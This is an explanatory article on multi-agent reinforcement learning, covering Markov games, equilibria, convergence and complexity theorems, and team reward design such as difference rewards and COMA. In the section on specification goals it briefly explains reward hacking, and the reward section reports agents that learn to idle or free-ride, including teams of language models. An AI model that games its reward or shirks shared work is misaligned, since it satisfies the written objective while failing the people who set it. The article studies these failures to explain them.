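# Getting intended behaviour from multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why partial success may not justify deployment

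## What multi-agent reinforcement learning is and what counts as success

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which two or more agents learn by trial and error while they share an environment and affect each other's results. An agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) cites research on agents that steer warehouse robots, play board games, drive cars and place orders in markets.

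Designers of such systems write down a numerical reward and let the agents learn how to earn it, which saves writing rules for every situation. But the agents may earn the reward in ways nobody wanted, or behave as intended only under the conditions they trained in. Much of the field's theory and testing bears on how to get the intended behaviour and whether a system that shows it only some of the time is fit for use.

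### From one agent to several

With a single agent, reinforcement learning repeats a short loop. The agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is just a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

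$$E[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that must carry samples to its base. If it takes the direct route down a steep slope, half the time it arrives (+10) and half the time it falls off a cliff and breaks (−10), so the expected return is zero. A detour past two sites takes a day for each site (−1 a day) and carries a risk of about 0.3 of getting stuck (−3), but its expected return before discounting is still more than 4, and the best policy is to take it.

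In that model, other agents can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, as Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. He proposed the Markov game (also called a stochastic game) as a more general framework. It has a set of states and a set of agents, each with its own set of actions and reward function. The agents act simultaneously, and their actions form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The environment moves from state $s$ to $s'$ with a probability that depends on the joint action, and agent $i$ receives the reward $R_i(s, a, s')$. The agents' policies together form the joint policy. Each agent's reward therefore depends on policies it does not control, and these keep changing while the other agents learn, a difficulty known as non-stationarity.

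Agents rarely observe the full state. A robot's camera may cover only one aisle, or a message from another robot may get lost. The partially observable version of the game gives each agent its own observation function, which determines what the agent observes in each state and how noisy those observations are. A single observation may not contain enough information, so the policy uses the agent's history of observations.

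Three robots in a warehouse might each have six possible actions: move in one of four directions, pick up an item, or do nothing. A designer could control all three with a single agent, which would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions at every step. Albrecht and colleagues make the same count for three robots that gather items on a grid, and note that most standard single-agent algorithms do not scale easily even to this toy problem. Five robots have 7,776 joint actions, and ten have more than 60 million. If each robot has its own agent, each agent chooses among six actions.

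The textbook also compares both arrangements on a small task, in which two robots collect two items on an 11 by 11 grid and one item needs both robots to lift it. In one arrangement a central learner chose among 36 joint actions, and in the other each robot learned independently with its own six actions. Averaged over 50 training runs, the independent learners improved faster, but both methods eventually found the same best joint policy, which clears the grid in 13 steps. Central learning becomes impractically slow as robots are added. A central controller also needs a fast, reliable link to every robot for as long as the system runs, and cars in city traffic don't have one.

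*Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* warns against assuming that adding agents always multiplies the number of joint actions. If a power plant has 1,000 control settings, the number of combinations is the same whether one agent handles them all or fifty agents divide them up. Dividing the settings gives each agent a smaller choice, but the agents' choices must still work well together, and no single agent makes them all.

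### Cooperation, competition and the equilibrium

In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a purely competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. All other settings are mixed. Drivers, for example, all want to avoid a crash, but each also wants to get home quickly.

The designer often decides which setting applies by choosing the reward. If every warehouse robot receives +1 whenever any of them completes an order, the robots are a team, although the shared reward doesn't identify which robot earned it (the credit assignment problem). If each robot receives +1 only for its own orders, the same robots are in a mixed setting, and one can gain by reaching an item before another.

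"Best policy" has a plain meaning for one agent, and for a team with one shared reward. Once rewards differ, designers need some other standard, and the usual one is the equilibrium: a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. If $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, $\pi_i$ its policy and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone else, the condition is

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

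An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everybody. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use (agent 1's reward comes first in each cell):

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Agent 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for agent 2, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets −3. Each would get −1 if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Two robots that meet at a narrow junction face a social dilemma if pushing in always saves a robot a little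 time but the aisle jams when both push in. An algorithm that reliably finds the equilibrium in this table meets the usual technical standard, even though that outcome has the lowest total reward.

Herrmann and Abel's University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list two further shortcomings of equilibria. First, an equilibrium may not specify what the agents should do after a disturbance pushes them off their usual course, which matters a good deal for machines that people might bump into. Second, a game may have several equilibria. In the slides' coordination game, both agents receive 10 if they choose the same option, A or B, and nothing if they choose differently. "Both A" and "both B" are equally good equilibria, so the payoffs don't determine which one the learners will reach. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. If an agent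 from a pair that settled on A is matched with an agent from a pair that settled on B, both receive nothing, although each came from a successful training run.

### How designers train several agents

In competitive games the common method is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, current or past. The opponent improves as fast as the learner does, and weaknesses in the agent's play show up because its own copies exploit them. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, reached champion level in this way. (Some authors use "self-play" more loosely, for any training in which all the agents run the same learning algorithm.)

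For teams, the usual method is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes as the most common type in the field. Training uses information that the agents will lack when they work. In a typical version, each warehouse robot's policy chooses an action from only that robot's observation $o_i$, so $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how good the situation is, and it may take the full state and all three robots' actions as input, written $Q_i(s, a_1, a_2, a_3)$. These estimates guide changes to the policies. Once training ends, the designers drop the critic, and each robot runs on its own policy.

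Full information about every robot is much easier to supply in a simulator than on a warehouse floor. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the centralised phase typically takes place in simulation, while execution happens in the actual environment. Both training methods therefore produce agents shaped by the conditions they trained in. A self-play agent has only encountered versions of itself, and a robot trained with two particular teammates has learned habits that fit those two in a simulated warehouse.

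### What the designer wants, writes and gets

Discussions of failure in this field easily go wrong because "the goal" can mean any of three things, which can differ: the behaviour the designer wants, the reward the designer wrote, or what the trained agents pursue in practice.

The rover shows how the written reward can differ from what the designer wants. Suppose the designer had forgotten to penalise losing the rover, so that a fall gave a reward of 0 instead of −10. The slope would then be worth 5 on average, and the detour would still be worth less than 5. The best policy under that reward would send the rover down the slope, where it has a 50% chance of being destroyed. This would be a case of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the objective as written without achieving the outcome the designer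 intended. Many researchers also call it reward hacking.

Designers can make this kind of mistake even when the aim is clear to them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes designers who could state their preferences exactly given enough time, but who have almost no time and remain unsure which formula captures those preferences. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the reward, so omitting wet floors from the simulator is a specification mistake, just as omitting a penalty is.

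Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind and check that it works in those, but they may not have thought about others at all. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they considered, so an agent has reason to be careful in new ones.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that even a correctly specified reward can fail to produce the desired behaviour, because current algorithms that train neural networks by reward are not guaranteed to find the best policy. In practice, engineers search for a reward that leads their particular algorithm to a policy they find satisfactory, and each attempt requires an expensive training run.

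For a single agent, this allows a rough diagnosis. If the reward is high but the behaviour is bad, the designer should check the reward, and if the reward is low, the designer should check the training. Diagnosis is harder with several agents. Each robot may have a reward that is sensible on its own and may be doing the best it can given what the others do, yet the robots still jam the aisle because they have settled into a bad equilibrium.

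### Four questions that define partial success

A MARL system is a partial success if it meets its goal under the conditions of its training but not reliably beyond them. Four questions make this definite:

- Does the result repeat across training runs?
- Does it survive a hostile opponent?
- Does it hold with unfamiliar partners?
- Does it hold outside the simulator?

Not all of these questions apply to every system. A chess program needs no body, and a closed fleet of robots from one maker may never share a floor with another maker's robots. But a "yes" to one question is weak evidence about the rest, and published results often answer only one or two.

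The network's starting values and the actions that agents try during training are partly random, so two runs of the same program can produce different joint policies. Researchers usually report an average, but very different behaviour can produce the same average. When Albrecht and colleagues trained three robots to collect three items on a larger grid, the score settled around 0.5, meaning that the robots collected half the items on average. A team that always collects half would get that score, as would a team that collects everything in every other episode and nothing in the rest. Averages over runs are ambiguous in the same way, and a buyer gets the policies from only one run.

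For hostile opponents, game theory has a measure called exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain by playing the best possible response to a fixed policy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent that always plays rock draws every game against a copy of itself but loses every game to an opponent that plays paper. An agent that picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Both agents average zero against their own copies, so telling them apart requires an opponent that tries to exploit them.

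Cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs, tests for the problem with options A and B in the coordination game. Ad hoc teamwork is a harder version, in which an agent must cooperate with partners, including people, whose behaviour it does not know beforehand. There has been little evidence on this. In 2012, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compared several learning algorithms on small payoff-table games, in groups where agents used different algorithms, and found that none was clearly best. In 2024, Albrecht and colleagues knew of no comparable study for algorithms based on deep learning.

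The sim-to-real gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from its simulator to the physical world, where wheels slip, sensors return noise and messages arrive late. With several robots, these errors can also compound. If one robot arrives two seconds late, its teammates may face a situation that never came up in training, and their responses may then put the late robot in another unfamiliar situation.

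## What theory proves about agents that learn at the same time

Convergence proofs for single-agent reinforcement learning assume that the environment works the same way throughout learning, so that the agent's estimates settle as it gathers experience. This assumption fails when several agents learn at the same time, because each agent's environment changes as the others update their policies, a problem called non-stationarity. A warehouse robot may learn that the left aisle is usually clear while another robot still prefers the right aisle. By the time the first robot acts on this estimate, the other may have learned the same thing. Gathering more data only partly helps, because the older data describe policies the other agents no longer follow.

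### Two learners that circle each other

The effect appears even in a simple game where player 1 chooses a number $x$ and player 2 chooses a number $y$. Player 1 receives $u_1 = xy$ and player 2 receives $u_2 = -xy$, so the game is zero-sum. Its only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because at any other point at least one player can gain by changing their number.

Each player learns by a standard single-agent method, a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff. The slope of $xy$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the slope of $-xy$ with respect to $y$ is $-x$. If both players step at the same moment with step size $a$, their new positions are

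$$x' = x + ay, \qquad y' = y - ax.$$

Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + a^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by the factor $1 + a^2$ at every step, wherever the players start. With $a = 0.1$, after 100 steps it is about 2.7 times as large and the pair has gone round the equilibrium about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but $1 + a^2$ exceeds 1 for every step size. With infinitely small steps, the pair would circle forever at its starting distance.

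Each player learns correctly by single-agent standards. If player 2 held $y$ fixed at any nonzero value, every step by player 1 would raise player 1's payoff.

A small change to the rule makes the players converge in this game. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure the slopes there, then return to where they started and take the real step using those slopes. Each real step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - a^2 + a^4$, so with $a = 0.1$ it falls to about 37% of its starting value in 100 steps. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list the extragradient method among several that provably converge in zero-sum games. They add that such successes encourage the hope of finding one simple algorithm that reliably converges in all games.

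### Limits on any learning rule

Agents that learn independently adjust their policies using their own rewards, usually without knowing what the other agents are rewarded for. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategy but only on that player's own payoff function. They proved that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

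One of their examples has three players with two options each. Player 1 gains by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 by choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 by choosing differently from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player picks each option with probability 1/2.

Suppose one of player 3's payoffs rises from 1 to about 1.08. Player 3 must still be indifferent between its options at equilibrium, so player 1's equilibrium probability moves from 0.50 to 0.52, while those of players 2 and 3 stay at 1/2. A rule that converges in the altered game must stop changing at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule for player 1 works the same way in both. If it keeps player 1 at 0.52 in the altered game, it also does so in the original game, where player 1's equilibrium probability is 0.50.

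The same reasoning applies to any value near 1/2 and to the other two players. If one player drifts slightly from 1/2 while the others stay there, its rule does not pull it back. A stable equilibrium needs such a pull. Specifically, the three players' responses to their own drift must add up to a negative number, but here each is zero.

The proof assumes that the learning rule works in continuous time, varies smoothly, contains no randomness and reacts only to current strategies, and that small deviations die away at an exponential rate. It also requires the games considered to include all those with payoffs very close to the example's. Relaxing the conditions on the rule allows some exceptions. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium with probability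 1, provided the game has one in which nobody randomises. They describe these rules as search procedures, and with many agents, searching through the joint actions can take a very long time.

Another way around the problem is to give each learner extra internal memory, such as a running estimate of where the other players' strategies are heading. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, learners of this kind learned the equilibrium of a counterexample game from the 2003 paper. The obstacle in that game was the combination of uncoupled learning and a rule that tracks only current strategies.

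How much this matters in MARL depends on who does the training. A designer who trains a whole team in one simulator knows every reward function, so the training doesn't have to be uncoupled. Firms whose agents learn in the same market, or carmakers whose vehicles learn on the same roads, don't know each other's reward functions.

Milionis and colleagues dropped the uncoupled condition. In their theorem, a rule may use every player's payoffs in any way, as long as it is continuous and has no randomness or memory. Their example is a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six straight segments within the space of joint strategies. A rule that drew every starting point onto the loop, and had exactly the loop as its resting place, would continuously shrink a solid space without a hole onto a loop with one, which is topologically impossible. Every rule the theorem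 covers must therefore leave some joint strategies outside the loop from which play never settles on it, or to which play can keep returning.

Aiming for an approximate equilibrium doesn't remove the problem. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the same obstruction appears when the resting place is the set of joint strategies at which no player could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy alone, for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.09. It also persists under small changes to every payoff in the example, so the example is not an isolated case.

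The abstract states the result more broadly than this, as the existence of games in which any dynamics fails to reach an equilibrium from some starting points. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, narrows the claim considerably. It points out that a trivial rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game, by picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. However, the players must know an equilibrium before they can use this rule. The theorem excludes only rules that meet a stronger standard of convergence, under which all the equilibria on a connected loop have equal standing. The exact-equilibrium version also relies on ties among the payoffs, which almost all games lack.

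### How hard an equilibrium is to find

John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof gives no practical way to find one. Nobody has found an efficient (polynomial-time) method for finding equilibria in general, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

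The complexity class for this problem is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. Problems in this class are like searching a maze of one-way corridors, where each room has at most one entrance and one exit. The search starts in a room with an exit but no entrance. Following the corridors eventually leads to a room with no exit, so a solution always exists. But a short description can define a maze with exponentially many rooms, and no efficient general shortcut is known.

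Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in that class. Chen and Deng extended the result to two players within months of the proof's first circulation. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) cover later work, including Rubinstein's proof that, under suitable assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even approximate equilibria of all two-player games when the allowed error is a small constant.

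These results constrain learning because a computer can simulate learners. If some learning rule reached equilibrium in every two-player game after polynomially many steps, each quick to compute, simulating it would be an efficient algorithm for PPAD. As Daskalakis and colleagues write, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." The "probably" is needed because nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack efficient algorithms. Researchers believe they do because decades of attempts to find one have failed.

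PPAD-completeness also doesn't exclude a rule that uses little computation at each step but takes exponentially many steps to converge. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule converges in every game unless PPAD problems have efficient algorithms. They proved versions of this for two families of rules and for any rule with an easily computed measure of progress towards equilibrium. The general conjecture remains open, and they give a formal reason why the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

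### What no-regret learning achieves

Simple learners can achieve more modest goals, such as low regret. An agent's *regret* is the difference between what it earned over many rounds and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other agents' actions unchanged. Several algorithms keep regret low against any opponents while observing only the agent's own rewards. For one such algorithm, total regret after $T$ rounds with $B$ available actions grows roughly as $\sqrt{TB}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with six actions has an average regret of about 0.024 per round after 10,000 rounds, if rewards run from 0 to 1.

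When all the agents learn this way, their play approaches a looser kind of equilibrium than Nash equilibrium. Much like a traffic light, a device could draw a joint action at random and tell each agent its part. The draw is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no agent would do better on average by ignoring the device and always playing one fixed action. If every agent's average regret over the past rounds is zero, a device that picks one of those rounds at random and repeats it meets this condition almost by definition. Low-regret play therefore gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium also meets the condition, but so do many other patterns of play.

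Hart and Mas-Colell found it interesting that uncoupled learners can reach an equilibrium based on coordination but cannot be sure of reaching one that requires none. They half-jokingly proposed a conservation law that some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the learning rule.

In two-player zero-sum games, this is enough to make the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, but their current strategies may not approach one. In the game with $x$ and $y$, players who take infinitely small steps circle (0, 0) without getting any closer, even though their average over each full circle is exactly (0, 0). Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that guarantees about averages can hold while round-by-round play cycles or is formally chaotic. An engineer who deploys the policies from the end of training is therefore deploying the strategies from one point in the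 cycle, not the average. Using the average would mean saving policies throughout training and drawing among them, and outside two-player zero-sum games all the agents would generally have to draw the same saved round.

Low regret does not guarantee a good result either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so agents with vanishing regret end up defecting almost all the time.

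These guarantees concern repeated play of a single payoff table, but robots in a warehouse move through many states. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) considered *stationary* policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, regardless of how much time has passed. A single agent can efficiently learn a nearly optimal stationary policy. They proved that with several agents, finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

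The result covers two-player, turn-based games with a discount factor of 1/2, which makes a reward ten steps away count for about a thousandth of its value. If the equilibrium condition must hold from every state, the problem remains hard even when a fixed margin of error is allowed. If the condition need only hold on average over the starting states, the proof for a fixed margin depends on an unproved conjecture. Without that conjecture, the proof covers only a margin that shrinks as the number of states grows.

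In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, so a coordinating device has nothing to coordinate. A coarse correlated equilibrium then becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to compute. This left open whether the hardness came from turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem is still PPAD-complete when both players affect the rewards but only one controls the movement between states, even with two actions per player.

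Policies that may also depend on the number of steps taken avoid this barrier. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give an algorithm that learns an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of this type in polynomial time, if the agents share a source of random numbers. The number of practice episodes it needs is at most proportional, apart from logarithms, to

$$\frac{H^{10} S^3 \max_i A_i}{\epsilon^3},$$

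where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A_i$ the number of actions open to agent $i$, and $\epsilon$ the margin of error. The formula contains the largest individual action set and not the number of joint actions, so ten robots with six actions each contribute a factor of only 6. A family of methods called V-learning has the same advantage, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that its policies depend on the history of play.

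Although the bound is polynomial, it is far too large to use for planning a training run. For 10 steps, 100 states, six actions and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives $6 \times 10^{19}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm might need far fewer, since this is an upper bound.

### Teams that share a reward but see different things

These difficulties can arise without conflicting interests. Finding the best joint policy is hard even for a team with one shared reward, and harder if each agent sees only part of the situation.

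Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), studied such teams under a fixed time limit shorter than the number of states. Each agent must choose its actions from its own history of observations, and the question is whether any joint policy earns at least a given expected reward. With one agent that sees the full state, an algorithm can answer this efficiently. With two or more agents that each have their own observations, the question is complete for NEXP, a class of problems whose proposed solutions may take exponential time to write down and check. NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so planning for such a team is provably hard, whereas PPAD problems are only believed to be hard.

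The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations between decisions. Over three decisions it can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, and a policy assigns an action to each, so there are $2^7 = 128$ policies. For five decisions there are $2^{31}$, about two billion, and for ten there are $2^{1023}$, a number with 308 digits. For a team of two such agents, the number of joint policies is the square of the number for one agent.

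Bernstein and colleagues built their proof on a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares on a grid and tells each agent about one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its own square without seeing the other's. The team is certain to avoid a penalty only if both agents follow a single plan, agreed in advance, in which all neighbouring tiles match. The grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem.

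The result holds even when the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. In that case, a central controller that received both observations would face an ordinary single-agent problem. Centralised training can use both observations in the simulator, but finding the best policies is still hard in general, because each agent must act on its own observations once training ends.

### Which equilibrium the learners reach

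Even when learning converges, it may converge to the wrong outcome. The *stag hunt* is the standard example. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each receives 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone receives nothing, and one who hunts hare receives 3 whatever the other does.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

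Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag yields $4p$ on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag has the higher average reward only when $p$ is above 3/4.

Learners usually begin by trying each action about equally often. At $p = 1/2$, stag is worth 2 and hare is worth 3, so both learners shift towards hare. This lowers $p$ and makes stag worth even less. If both take gradient steps of size 0.05, each step changes $p$ by $0.05(4p - 3)$, and they hunt only hare after seven steps. If they started at $p = 0.8$, the same learners would hunt only stag after nine steps.

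The two hunters may also start with different probabilities of hunting stag. With small gradient steps, they reach the stag equilibrium only if those probabilities add up to more than 1.5, which is true of one eighth of all possible starting pairs.

The stag hunt is also a *potential game*. In such games a single function, the potential, rises or falls by exactly the amount that a player gains or loses by changing its own action. Several uncoupled learning rules provably converge in potential games, because a player who improves its own payoff also raises the potential. Here the potential can be 1 when both hunt stag, 0 when they differ and 3 when both hunt hare, so it is highest when both hunt hare, which pays each of them less than when both hunt stag.

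A designer who knew all this could lower the payoff for hare from 3 to 1. The threshold would drop to 1/4, and learners starting at 1/2 would move towards stag. In larger games, the designer may not know that a better equilibrium exists. Biggar and colleagues cite proofs that deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for doing so is very unlikely. They see no principled and computationally feasible way to solve the problem of multiple equilibria.

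### Do worst-case theorems predict ordinary practice?

Most of these results are about worst cases. They show that no method succeeds on every game in some class, but a method could still succeed on nearly all the games anyone cares about. The hard examples in the PPAD proofs consist of small artificial games wired together to imitate a circuit, a structure that warehouse tasks don't share.

There is good evidence that methods often do better than the worst-case results suggest. Daskalakis and colleagues note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for finding equilibria in two-player games, appears to be efficient in practice, although nobody has found a polynomial-time method for the problem. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that, with three or more players, no simple learning rule of the kind it studies always reaches a pure equilibrium, in which no player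 randomises, in every game that has one. The smallest three-player games are an exception. But when the number of players is large relative to the number of actions, one such rule succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium. Simple methods such as PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm that engineers often run separately for each agent, also have a good record in simulated team games.

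Other evidence suggests that the trouble isn't confined to unusual cases. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that no algorithm can find equilibria efficiently even after small random changes to the payoffs, unless every PPAD problem has an efficient randomised algorithm. For some other problems, such changes remove the hard cases. Milionis and colleagues also cite numerical studies in which chaotic learning appears typical of general games, and proofs that, in almost all games, a large family of no-regret methods fails to settle at equilibria that involve randomisation.

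The two bodies of evidence cover different kinds of games, and neither is a representative sample of what engineers build. A random payoff table has none of the structure of a warehouse, and that structure may make learning easier or harder. The theorems don't justify predicting that a given system will fail, but they do mean that an engineer who expects convergence needs a reason specific to the task, such as a proof that it is a two-player zero-sum game, or test results. Such a proof no longer applies if a third learner joins. Test results cover only the game the agents played in the test, so they may not hold after a new reward, robot or competitor changes it.

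## Why rewarding a group is harder than rewarding one agent

The theorems about learning take each agent's reward as given, but a designer has to choose it. For a single agent, the designer needs a formula that matches the intended behaviour. Rewarding a team is harder because even a formula that measures the team's success perfectly gives each agent little information about how its own actions contributed.

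Suppose ten warehouse robots each contribute an amount $g_i$ to the day's result, and every robot receives the total, $G = g_1 + \dots + g_{10}$, as its reward. If the contributions vary independently with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $G$ is $10\sigma^2$. Each robot's own contribution accounts for a tenth of that variance, and the rest is noise to its learning algorithm. With a hundred robots, each robot's share falls to 1%.

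This noise lengthens training. Suppose a robot is comparing two actions, one of which contributes 1 more on average than the other, and each robot's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 whichever action is taken. To measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5, the robot needs 8 trials of each action if it observes its own contribution, and 80 if it observes only the total. Even 80 is too few, because the other nine robots are also learning and their average contributions drift.

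A group's reward is rarely a simple sum of its members' contributions. In a foraging task that Albrecht and colleagues use, robots and items have levels, and a group can collect an item only if its combined level is high enough. If two robots collect an item together while a third tries and fails because its level is too low, all three receive +1. The third robot then becomes more likely to repeat its useless attempt and the moves that led to it. A shared reward can also discourage good actions. *A brief summary of challenges in Multi-agent RL* (2020), a blog post, describes an agent that takes the best available action while its teammates are exploring and choose poor ones. The team's reward is poor, so the agent learns to avoid the right action.

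### Idle agents and selfish agents

A shared reward gives every robot the same amount, including one that does nothing. Whether a robot gains by idling depends on whether the penalty for working falls on that robot or on the group. Suppose each of ten robots adds 10 to a shared total by working, and the total is split equally, but each working robot loses 2 from its own share. If all ten work, each ends up with 8. A robot that idles while the other nine work gets 9, because working would add only 1 to its share and it would lose 2. Every robot has the same incentive to idle, but if they all do, they all get nothing. This is free riding, a form of social dilemma. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the shared total instead, each worker raises the total by 8 and no robot gains by idling.

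Agents can become idle even without that incentive. The blog post describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy first. When a second agent then tries new actions, it mostly disturbs the first and lowers the shared reward, so it learns to stay inactive. Researchers have also observed idle agents in teams of language models.

Rewarding each robot for its own orders removes the reward for idling, but also the reward for helping. A robot that waits at a junction might complete one order fewer while two others complete three more between them. Waiting gains the team two orders but lowers the robot's own reward, so training teaches it not to wait. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) that individual rewards often fail to encourage this kind of sacrifice.

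### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Difference rewards, which Foerster and colleagues credit to Wolpert and Tumer, combine features of both schemes. If $z$ describes what all the agents did, agent $i$ receives

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i),$$

where the second term is the reward the team would have earned if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing, and everyone else had acted as they did. In the foraging task, the robot that failed to lift its item gets 1 − 1 = 0. Each of the two successful robots gets 1 − 0 = 1, because the item would have stayed put without it. At the junction, with pushing in as the default, the robot that waits gets +2.

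Agent $i$'s choice does not affect the second term of $D_i$, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount, and the robot cannot gain at the team's expense. The subtraction also removes noise. When ten contributions simply add up, the other nine appear in both terms and cancel.

Computing the second term requires the reward for something that didn't happen. A simulator can supply it by running one extra simulation per agent, but many environments can't be reset to an exact earlier state. Foerster and colleagues give the strategy game StarCraft and the real world as examples. Other researchers have trained a model to estimate the missing reward, but the model introduces its own errors.

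Choosing the default action is also difficult. Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a robot beside a shelf, but a car that does nothing in moving traffic causes a crash, so almost any real action earns a large positive difference. The best action stays the same under any default, but a poor default can bring back the noise the method was supposed to remove. Researchers are still working on this choice, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes a default that evolves.

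### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues avoid both requirements in a method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). It relies on the central critic used in centralised training, which estimates the team's return $Q(s, a)$. In place of a default action, COMA averages over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by its current policy:

$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')).$$

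Here $h_i$ is the agent's own history of observations and actions. Suppose a robot's policy is to lift with probability 0.5, wait with probability 0.25 and drive on with probability 0.25. Given its teammates' actions, the critic estimates a return of 10 for lifting and 4 for either alternative. The average weighted by the policy's probabilities, called the baseline, is 7. Subtracting it gives lifting a score of +3 and the other two actions −3. The raw returns are all positive and would have reinforced every action to some degree. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out, the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it doesn't bias learning.

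The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and produces one estimate for each action the agent could take. With ten robots that can each take six actions, it has six outputs instead of one for each of about 60 million joint actions.

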